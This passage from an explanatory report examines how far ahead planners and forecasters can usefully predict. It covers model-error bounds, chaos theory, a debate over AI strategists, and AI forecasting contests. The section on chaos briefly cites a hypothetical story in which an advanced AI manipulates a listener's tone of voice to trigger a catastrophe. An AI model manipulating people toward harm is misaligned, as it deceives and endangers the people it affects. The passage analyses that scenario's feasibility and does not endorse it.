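The quantity e measures uncertainty about the model and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The term H_eval − H is the loss from planning too short a distance ahead, and it disappears when the planning horizon H equals H_eval, the horizon over which the planner is judged. The term 2H²e is the loss from relying on a flawed model, and it grows with the square of the planning horizon.

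For example, let H_eval be 100 steps and e be 0.01. A planning horizon of 10 gives a limit of 90 + 2 = 92, a horizon of 25 gives 75 + 12.5 = 87.5, and a horizon of 100 gives 200. The best choice is 25. With four times as much data, e falls to 0.005 and the best horizon doubles to 50. (This treats e as fixed for a given amount of data. In the full formula it also rises somewhat with H.)

Long horizons also make a planner prone to overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. A planner picks the policy that looks best in its model, and some policies look good only because of the model's errors. When γ is 0 and no two actions tie for the highest immediate reward, only one policy can be best, whatever the model predicts about later states. As γ approaches 1, far more policies could be best, depending on the model's predictions. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions,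 at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be.

The formula is too pessimistic to set a planner's horizon in practice. In that small world, getting e down to 0.01 with 95% confidence could take about 68,000 tries of each action in each state. But experiments confirmed the pattern it predicts. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds of that size, gave planners between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour, and evaluated their plans with a γ of 0.99. Planners did worst with very short or very long horizons and best in between. On average, the best planning γ was always well below 0.99, and it rose as the planners got more data.

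The same thing happened when the planner had an accurate simulator but too little computing time to use it fully. In a benchmark called RockSample, the planner sampled possible futures from its current position and acted on the results. A moderate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. Even a planner with a perfect model can have a limited useful horizon, because it can examine only a small share of possible futures.

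Recent systems show the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) tests a learned world model on four simulated control tasks, varying only how many steps ahead the planner predicts. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's normal setting of 6, and planning took more than three times as long. Short horizons kept their advantage even though the planner observes the real state and replans after every step.

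How far ahead a system should plan depends on how accurately it can predict the situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that learns how much error the model accumulates over different numbers of steps and uses this to choose a horizon for each situation. The bicycle-light system might plan three years ahead when ordering standard batteries but only six months ahead when entering a new country.

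*POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) extended the result of Jiang and colleagues to a planner that faces a series of related tasks. The planner combines data from the current task with an average from earlier ones, and gives the average more weight when the tasks are similar. Its model improves with each task, so it can plan further ahead even if it gets little data on any one of them. A single firm's records might never support a ten-year plan, but an AI system that had worked for thousands of similar firms could draw on much more data.

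### When prediction is not the bottleneck

The theory sets a limit on how badly a planner with a good model can do if it uses the model well. In two papers from August 2026, the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh studied a planner that didn't use its model well. The system, LeWorldModel, controls a dot in a simple environment of two rooms joined by a door. The model turns each image into a list of 192 numbers and predicts how the numbers will change after an action. The planner tries 300 sequences of actions in the model, keeps the 30 best, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. It looks 25 steps ahead, acts, and replans.

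In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) compared three trained versions of the model on the same 50 tasks at each distance. One-step error in the table is relative to that of a model that always predicts no movement, which would score 1. The "original" version is the one LeWorldModel's developers released.

| Version | One-step error | Goals reached, 25 steps away | Goals reached, 100 steps away (50 steps allowed) | Goals reached, 100 steps away (150 steps allowed) |
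|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Better prediction improved planning for nearby goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best for distant ones. With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate versions ended up further from the goal on average than random actions did. They tended to move too far, and allowing them more time barely helped.

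This is good evidence that accuracy one step ahead is a poor guide to long-range planning, but it does not show that worse prediction causes better planning, because the least accurate version took one frame at a time as input while the others took three, and each version came from a single training run. The same paper gives another reason for caution. In an experiment planned in advance and matched for distance, Singh found a 39-point difference between one version's success in reaching goals in the same room and in the other room, but the difference disappeared when the model was corrected.

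Singh's follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), traced the failure to how the planner scored its options. The corrected model still predicted well 75 steps ahead, three times the planner's horizon, with 19% of the error that would come from assuming nothing moved. But the planner scored each sequence of actions by how close the model's 192 numbers for the predicted state were to those for the goal, and this score was informative only when the dot was near the goal. It barely changed once the dot was more than about 80 units away, in an arena roughly 192 units across, and beyond about 120 units it tended to improve as the dot moved farther from the goal.

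Singh left the model unchanged and replaced the score with an estimate of how many steps it would take to get from one image to another, based on how far apart pairs of images were in recorded sequences. With the old score, the corrected version's success rate had fallen from 94% for goals 25 steps away to 26% for goals 100 steps away. With the new score, it was 98% at both distances. When the planner was allowed only 50 steps, its success rate on the distant goals rose from 20% to 92%.

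A simpler replacement, straight-line distance based on the dot's estimated position, raised success on distant goals to 88%. The travel-time estimate worked better because it accounted for the wall. For pairs of points the same distance apart, the estimate was 24% higher on average when the points were in different rooms. The planner needed an estimate of how hard the goal would be to reach from each state.

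In this case, then, prediction was not the main limit. The planner predicted only 25 steps and used a rough estimate for the rest of the journey. That estimate is also a kind of long-range forecast, but Singh's system learned it directly instead of chaining predictions all the way to the goal, so it avoided much of the compounding of errors. An AI system that fails at long tasks may therefore already predict well enough, and a small change to how it evaluates its options could let it handle much longer tasks.

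Prediction accuracy mattered more in the original version, which had a one-step error of 0.410. The travel-time score raised its success on distant goals only from 14% to 34%, while the simpler position score raised it to 70%. Singh had first trained the travel-time estimate on real images, but the planner applied it to predicted states. Its error was 74% higher on those states because they had drifted from real ones. Training on predicted states as well reduced the gap to 11%, and the 34% result includes this improvement. A good objective can therefore compensate for short simulations, though a sophisticated one may need an accurate predictor to work.

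Singh concludes that with a sound objective, the most accurate predictor becomes the best long-range planner. The comparison is uneven because the corrected version uses a new score while the early version uses the old one. The experiments also cover only one very simple environment, with no other agents and no randomness. They show that a planner can fail for reasons other than prediction, but we can't tell from them how often this happens in real-world planning systems.

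### Does success over long horizons require an accurate model?

The simulation lemma shows that an accurate model is enough to evaluate plans well. Conversely, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to n sub-goals must have learned an accurate model. Their theorem assumes a finite world that the agent can fully observe, with fixed transition probabilities and a route between any two states.

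An agent that achieves 10% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 901 sub-goals must estimate the probability of a 50/50 outcome to within about 0.07. An agent that achieves 90% of the best possible rate on goals with up to 101 sub-goals needs the same accuracy. Frequent failure is therefore not evidence of a poor model if the tasks are long enough and the agent still succeeds at a consistent fraction of the best possible rate.

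Richens and colleagues also tested agents that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. They trained agents on increasing amounts of experience in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model from the agents' choices, and its average error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

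Cifuentes later showed that the result also holds for somewhat less general agents. It is enough for them to handle long goals with two alternatives, which greatly reduces the number of goals they must master. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires that they always achieve more than half the best possible success rate. An observer also recovers a less accurate model from these agents.

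These results prove that an agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also don't show that the agent knows much about rare events. If an event has a 1% chance of following some action, the agent with 101 sub-goals and 90% of the best success rate could be wrong about that chance by up to 1.5 percentage points, so it might treat the event as impossible. For the bicycle-light firm, a rare event such as a battery recall could decide whether the plan succeeds.

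Another important assumption is that probabilities stay fixed. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent in a stable market might only need to know that battery prices and rivals' prices tend to fall together. If the market changed, it might also need to know whether one causes the other.

The theorem is about general agents. An agent that can reach one distant goal need not have an accurate model of everything else. Similarly, Singh's least accurate version reached 80% of distant positions, although its predictor was only slightly better than assuming that nothing moves.

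Richens and colleagues also conclude that training an agent to succeed at a wide range of long tasks must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. Where learning such a model is infeasible, nobody can guarantee that the agent will succeed at long tasks in general, and it will have to learn some things while acting, no faster than the results arrive. If the data needed to model the bicycle-light market do not exist, no system can reliably achieve every ten-year goal in that market, though one might still become the market leader.

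## How far ahead can anyone predict?

How far ahead anyone can predict depends on how quickly small errors grow. Astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead because small errors about the Moon's position grow slowly. Errors about the state of the atmosphere grow so fast that weather forecasters lose most of their skill within two weeks.

### How chaos limits prediction

Scientists call a system chaotic if small errors in describing its present state grow exponentially. After a time t,

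error ≈ initial error × exp(λt)

where λ (lambda) measures how fast errors grow. A forecast is useful until its error exceeds what the forecaster can tolerate, so

predictable period ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerable error / initial error)

The quantity 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows about 2.7 times.

Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends the forecast very little. Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who knows today's temperatures to within 0.1 degrees and can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees can predict ten days ahead, because the error reaches that limit after five doublings. Measuring about a thousand times more precisely allows ten more doublings, which adds only 20 days. A forecast for a day ten years from now would need an initial error of about 10⁻⁵⁴⁹ degrees.

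Precision extends predictions much further in a system that isn't chaotic than in one that is. A clock that may gain up to a second a day could be a minute fast after 60 days, while a clock a thousand times more precise would take 164 years to gain that much.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Most children learn to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so greater intelligence can't improve on their play. Planning in chess is hard but possible, and computers have beaten the best people at it since 1997. In pinball, no player can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers. If each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by ten, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to a centimetre after four bounces, and an error the width of an atom does so after eight. An AI player could still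 do better than people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

Nobody can eliminate errors on the scale of atoms, because quantum physics rules out perfectly precise measurement. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) concludes that some predictions are impossible for any intelligence. It puts the limit for detailed weather simulations at about ten days, after which they do worse than the historical average for the same place and time of year.

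A weather simulation can do worse than the historical average because it keeps producing specific forecasts after they have stopped being accurate. If the temperature on a given date varies around its average with variance σ², always predicting the average gives a mean squared error of σ². A simulation whose output has become unrelated to the real weather still produces realistic temperatures, which vary around the average with the same variance, so its mean squared error is σ² + σ² = 2σ². Forecasters reduce this problem by running many simulations from slightly different starting points and averaging the results.

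Edward Lorenz, the MIT mathematician who developed chaos theory, put the theoretical limit for weather forecasts at two weeks, but that limit may not be final. *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026) describes an AI model from the MIT climatologist Judah Cohen that is meant to forecast two to six weeks ahead, where other AI models and physical simulations fail. Forecasts at that range are usually for averages over a week or more, which can stay predictable for longer than a single day's weather.

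### What stays predictable

Forecasters can often predict a chaotic system's averages even when they can't predict individual events. For example, they can use past records to estimate how much rain Paris will get in a typical June, but they can't tell whether it will rain there on 14 June 2029. Heninger and Johnson point out two exceptions. In some chaotic systems the averages themselves change unpredictably, and in others a tiny difference at the start determines which of several lasting patterns the system settles into. The bicycle-light firm can expect sales to rise every autumn, but a new kind of battery could change the whole pattern of sales.

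Knowing that a system is chaotic says little about the limits of prediction unless we also know its Lyapunov time. AI Impacts gives a Lyapunov time of less than a second for chaotic activity in neurons, and probably at least 100,000 years for the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle. Chaos in the mantle is therefore no obstacle to forecasts over a human lifetime. (Earthquakes are hard to predict anyway, partly because nobody can measure what is happening inside a fault.)

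The figure for neurons matters for plans that depend on individual people. AI Impacts describes a story people sometimes tell about advanced AI, in which a system says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice, and that change sets off a chain of events ending in catastrophe. No system could plan this, because some link in the chain would depend on a chaotic process. AI Impacts also suggests that chaos in the brain would make people harder to manipulate. This is less convincing because, as one reader of Heninger and Johnson's post objected, people already manipulate each other all the time without predicting anyone's exact thoughts.

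It is hard to prove that markets and societies are chaotic in the strict sense, though AI Impacts thinks markets probably are to some extent. Markets are also hard to predict because people look for patterns and act on them, which can make the patterns disappear. If the bicycle-light firm discovers that discounts in early September win customers for the whole winter, its rivals will soon offer them too.

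### Does extra intelligence stop helping?

Barak and Edelman base their doubts about AI strategists on this kind of limit. Their first claim is that "there are diminishing returns to information-processing skills with longer horizons". More distant events are more uncertain and take more skill and data to predict, so at first a sophisticated forecaster has a large advantage over a simple one. But many real systems become unpredictable at some finite horizon, beyond which even the best forecaster does no better than a simple baseline, such as the historical average. They say that weather forecasts follow this pattern and that economic forecasts seem to.

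They don't mean that the world is chaotic in the formal sense, and the pattern can arise without chaos. Suppose the bicycle-light firm's monthly sales fluctuate around an average, and each month's gap from that average is 90% of the previous month's gap plus random noise. The best possible forecast h months ahead then explains 0.9²ʰ of the variation in sales. That is 81% at one month, 28% at six months, 8% at a year and 0.6% at two years. At two years, a brilliant analyst would have almost no advantage over someone who always predicted the average.

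Barak and Edelman also quote advice from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run forecasting tournaments for decades. Tetlock tells forecasters to work on moderately hard questions, where effort helps most, and to skip "clocklike" questions, which a rule of thumb can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can answer.

Their other evidence is the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of large companies 0.85 and members of parliament 0.7. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to long-range decisions, the people who make those decisions would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above the average.

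The chief executives' scores are weak evidence about forecasting. AI Impacts notes that the scores would look the same if chief executives also needed something else, such as charisma, and companies had to trade one against the other. It also disputes part of the theory, arguing that the skill needed for the best possible performance need not fall at long horizons, because it is difficult to find good rules of thumb for a chaotic system and learn to use them. The benefit of each extra bit of intelligence does fall, but Barak and Edelman have not shown that it falls to nearly zero.

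Vanessa Kosoy made the more basic objection that a limit on forecasting chaotic systems that stay within bounds, such as the weather, does not apply to wealth and technology. In many such systems, everything a forecaster knows about the starting point eventually becomes useless, because the system settles into the same fixed distribution of states wherever it began. Wealth and technology have physical limits too, but humanity is so far from them that both have kept growing without settling down. Kosoy concluded that AI could still have a large advantage in long-term planning.

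An investment of $1,000 grows to about $7,600 in 30 years at 7% a year, but only to about $2,400 at 3%. An investor doesn't need to predict any single year to know which rate is better, and the effect of choosing well grows with time.

Barak replied that the future has a predictable part and a chaotic part. Over the long run, the chaotic part is noise, and a fairly simple baseline best approximates the predictable part. Anyone can see that 7% is better than 3%. Barak added that complex rules tend to be more sensitive to noise, and mentioned theorems to that effect from the analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of mathematics.

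A simple example illustrates the idea behind those theorems. Suppose a forecaster knows ten yes-or-no facts about the present, and each has a 10% chance of flipping before the outcome. If the forecaster's rule depends on only one of the facts, it will be right 90% of the time. If it depends on whether the number of yeses is odd or even, each flip reverses the answer, and the rule will be right only 55% of the time.

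Kosoy was not persuaded, arguing that real processes run on many timescales at once and the slow ones set the conditions for the fast ones. A planner can therefore start from the slow processes and work back to what to do now. The bicycle-light firm might first note that cities are building more cycle lanes every year, then decide what kind of company that favours, and then consider next quarter's prices.

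Kosoy is right that chaos does not make long-term planning useless. As Barak answers, a predictable trend may still not favour the more intelligent planner, because everyone can see it. But his answer does not establish that people already know the best simple rules. A rule that depends on one fact out of ten thousand is simple and robust to noise, yet finding it could take great intelligence. A baseline that predicts total wealth well also may not help predict who will own it, which is what matters to anyone planning to lead a market.

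### Hurricane forecasts are still improving

Forecasters can also get better at predicting a chaotic system before they reach the limit on how far ahead it can be predicted. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model that can give an extra day of warning, because its three-day forecasts are about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. If errors doubled every two days, making the initial error 29% smaller would also gain a day.

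Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports a comparison of live storm forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. The comparison was made by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than every other publicly available model in the comparison, and it beat the center's official forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. Its advantage was especially clear four and five days ahead, so within this range forecasting skill mattered more at longer horizons.

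Hurricane Isaias hit Florida near Destin. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

Skill at one kind of forecast does not guarantee skill at another, even for the same storm. According to Lowry, DeepMind's model only matched the official forecasts of storm strength. A European AI model that predicted paths very well in 2025 was worse at predicting strength than a simple historical average. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell were the most accurate overall, but they changed erratically at first. The National Hurricane Center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials have to decide on evacuations.

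Developers are also reducing the initial error. The paper *WeatherNext 3* describes a newer Google DeepMind model that takes in the latest satellite data and can start a new forecast every hour. But all these gains are measured in hours or days, so they are consistent with Barak and Edelman's claim, which allows for large advantages at short horizons.

### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

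Weather forecasters get their results within days, but a forecaster who looks 25 years ahead may get only one set of results in a career. Researchers can avoid the wait by checking old predictions. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser did this for forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, but he found it hard to learn much from them.

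Many of the forecasts were too vague. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but researchers later found two sources whose figures differed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

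Even checkable forecasts may reveal little about skill. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a reader can't tell a confident prediction from a guess. Most exercises also had no baseline, and a forecaster can be right every time by predicting only obvious things, such as that the world's population will be above 5 billion in ten years. Few forecasters had much reason to aim for accuracy, since nobody seems to have planned to check their answers.

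Tetlock's tournaments avoided most of these problems but usually covered much shorter periods. In the Good Judgment Project, most questions closed within six months. Muehlhauser cites an unpublished analysis of the longer ones. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance at judging which outcome was more likely. Superforecasters, the people with the best records, did substantially better than chance, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. This suggests their accuracy might decline slowly over longer periods too, but the data stop at about a year.

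### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The best evidence on longer periods comes from a small side project of Tetlock's earlier research. Tetlock and colleagues asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probabilities of certain events within 5, 10 and 25 years, and scored the answers in 2022. Both groups judged which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also judged which borders would change through war, negotiation or secession.

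The researchers chose events that are uncommon but not extremely rare, and left out countries such as Iceland that would have made the questions too easy. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions. Experts were people who had worked on the subject professionally, and the rest were well-educated generalists. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 counted as nuclear experts. Of the 34 forecasters in 1997, 11 counted as nuclear experts and 9 as border experts.

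The table gives their average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "actual frequency" baseline gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. No forecaster could have known that share in advance, so the baseline is a demanding standard.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
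| Baseline: actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Baseline: no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders** | | | |
| Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Baseline: actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Baseline: no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Across all three periods, nuclear experts scored 0.034 and non-experts 0.057, where lower is better. Looking 25 years ahead, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to countries that later declared nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, experts had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092, and errors grew with the horizon 2.5 times as fast as on nuclear weapons.

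The border forecasts fit Barak and Edelman's claim fairly well. The forecasters' error was about a third lower than that of the demanding baseline at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25 years. On nuclear weapons, however, the experts only matched the baselines at 5 years, because almost nothing happened in that time and predicting no change was hard to beat. At 25 years, they had half the error of the demanding baseline. For events this slow, forecasting skill may begin to help only at horizons far beyond the limit of useful weather forecasts.

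Relying heavily on these numbers would be a mistake. All five nuclear events involved India, Pakistan or North Korea. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to choose from 11 probabilities from 0 to 1, so 65% of their answers were exactly zero. Tetlock and colleagues attribute the success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

A forecaster's record also reflects only the one history that happened, so someone who dismisses rare disasters can have an excellent record until one occurs. The nuclear experts gave a lower probability than others to a nuclear war by 2007, and scored better because there was none. If one had broken out in that period, they would have scored worse on the nuclear-war questions, with 0.85 against 0.73 for non-experts (lower is better).

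The nuclear forecasts also provide some evidence on the dispute between Kosoy and Barak. Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions may be enough to reproduce the experts' forecasts, such as whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions, force or aid could make it give up. This is the kind of simple rule Barak had in mind, and it worked over 25 years. But judging from the forecasts, the experts shared this reasoning and outsiders did not, so knowing which questions to ask was itself a skill. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that border experts may have had no advantage because political science has fewer lasting principles about what makes borders change.

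## How well do AI systems forecast?

By the end of 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that take days or months to settle. There is much less evidence about how well AI systems forecast years ahead or predict the effects of particular actions.

### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are leading general-purpose models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program called a scaffold that takes them through a long research process. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents to research parts of the question. After five minutes it answered 7% and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Its reasons included the 200 or more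 viruses that cause colds, 50 years of failed vaccine research, and the likelihood that few people would use a nasal spray regularly to prevent a mild illness.

The company Cassi AI has a forecasting system that combines several models. The system breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, and discards irrelevant or outdated documents. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. For the question of whether the bicycle-light firm's largest rival will cut its prices by June, the sub-questions might include how often the rival has cut prices in spring and how much unsold stock it has.

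The forecasting site Metaculus runs simpler bots to compare models. Each bot searches for news and gives the results to a model, along with a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The bot makes five forecasts this way and combines them.

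In the second quarter of 2025, one of these simple bots came second out of 96 in a Metaculus tournament. In spring 2026, the best of them came 18th out of 173, because newer models make better use of elaborate scaffolds. Metaculus also ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight did better at the higher one.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thought in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville reports a change of mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. De Neufville also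 writes that AI forecasters can't open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability or trust their own reasoning too much, and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

### Ten professionals against the ten best bots

Metaculus's FutureEval contests compare people and bots most directly, because both answer the same questions at nearly the same time. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site faced ten bots on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus picked the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the 99. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it together. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median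 of its members' answers.

The head-to-head score for a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. Suppose the bicycle-light firm's rival cuts its prices, and the bots had given this a 60% chance and the professionals 75%. The bots' score is 100 × ln(0.8), or about −22. If the forecasts had been the other way round, it would be +22. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

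| Contest | Bot team's average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20.03 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 49% instead of 60%. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) calculates that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time.

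The 95% confidence interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been slightly better. The change between spring and summer was too small to be meaningful, but the improvement since the second quarter of 2025 is far larger than luck could easily explain.

Only the best bots now forecast about as well as the professionals. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08 against the professionals. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

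### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup in which people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026, people came first and second and a Preseen bot came third. In early July, according to Alexander, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. By 20 August, a bot was leading with 661 points to the best person's 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second in September (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026), the first time an AI had won the Cup.

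With so few questions, luck strongly affects the ranking. De Neufville compares results like these to exhibition matches. These results are weaker evidence than FutureEval's, where Metaculus compares whole teams and calculates how much of the gap between them could be due to chance.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices or counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because AI systems are especially good at looking up data and calculating how often something has happened before.

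In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives later scores on the benchmark's index. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and models without special tuning just over 61. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for question difficulty. Someone who always answers 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100, so the best AI system nearly matched superforecasters, but both were far from perfect. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance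 to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

AI systems matched superforecasters sooner than most people expected. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033.

However, the superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and AI systems have been answering different ones since. The institute adjusts for differences in difficulty between the questions, but acknowledges that the comparison relies on "a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time". It promised new superforecasts for autumn 2026 and was still gathering them, according to Harford's October article.

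Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, also points out in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the superforecasters in the 2024 test worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which forecast better than individuals, and revise their answers as news comes in. The company considers some of the market questions too easy to test judgement. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a sports database can help to answer.

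Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports one forecaster's concern, raised in the February survey, that an AI system will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by luck because developers enter several systems every two weeks.

These are good reasons not to rely on ForecastBench alone. But FutureEval avoids the most serious of these problems, because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots and can discuss them. When Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* in July, it could still cite the professionals' large lead in Metaculus's earlier contests. That lead had almost disappeared in the spring result, which Metaculus didn't publish until September.

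### Do AI forecasters improve on the market price?

ForecastBench's prompts for market questions include the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays $1 implies a probability of about 36%, so a system could score fairly well by copying the price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

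In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) checked 527 entries with at least 50 settled market questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. This standard is slightly harsh because it uses the price on the day the forecast was due, which is ten days newer and a little more accurate than the price in the prompt. But many entries also do worse than the older price. Copying that older price every time would have earned 70.9 points on the market questions, and 75% of the entries on the leaderboard scored no more than that.

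Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6. If Dominus had set out to test only these two, both would have counted as beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers it fair to judge them this way because other people had singled them out before the analysis. So there is some evidence that one AI system adds information to the market price, about as strong as the evidence that the superforecasters do.

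The benchmark's own simple models did much worse. They scored 51.5 without the market price, barely better than answering 50% every time. They scored 68.1 with the price, but would have done better by submitting it unchanged. These models lack the research tools of the best systems, so their results do not show how Cassi's system would do without a price. About half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, which left little room for improvement.

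The Financial Times tested an AI system on forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, and the system was only as accurate as the market. According to Good Judgment, the system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI system put it below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one decision isn't enough to tell whether such confidence is justified.

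People who run AI forecasters report better results. One founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Even if that return is typical of the best systems, they need not be more accurate than the best human traders, because an AI system can examine hundreds of markets a week, including many where the error in the price is too small to be worth several hours of a person's time. The founder did not expect to repeat that return because the system had already taken the easiest profits.

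A planner would rarely have a market price to start from. No market offers odds on whether a bicycle-light maker will match a competitor's discount, for example, so a system skilled mainly at adjusting market prices would be of little use to a firm considering that discount. The system would need to estimate the odds from evidence, and the contests with market prices do not test that ability well.

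### Forecasts a year or more ahead

Most of the questions behind these results resolved within days to months. Metaculus asked its spring 2026 questions between January and April, and all had resolved by the end of May. The Metaculus Cup for autumn 2026 runs from 28 August to 1 January. ForecastBench has some longer questions, but Good Judgment noted in early 2026 that its resolved questions were mostly short-range and data-rich.

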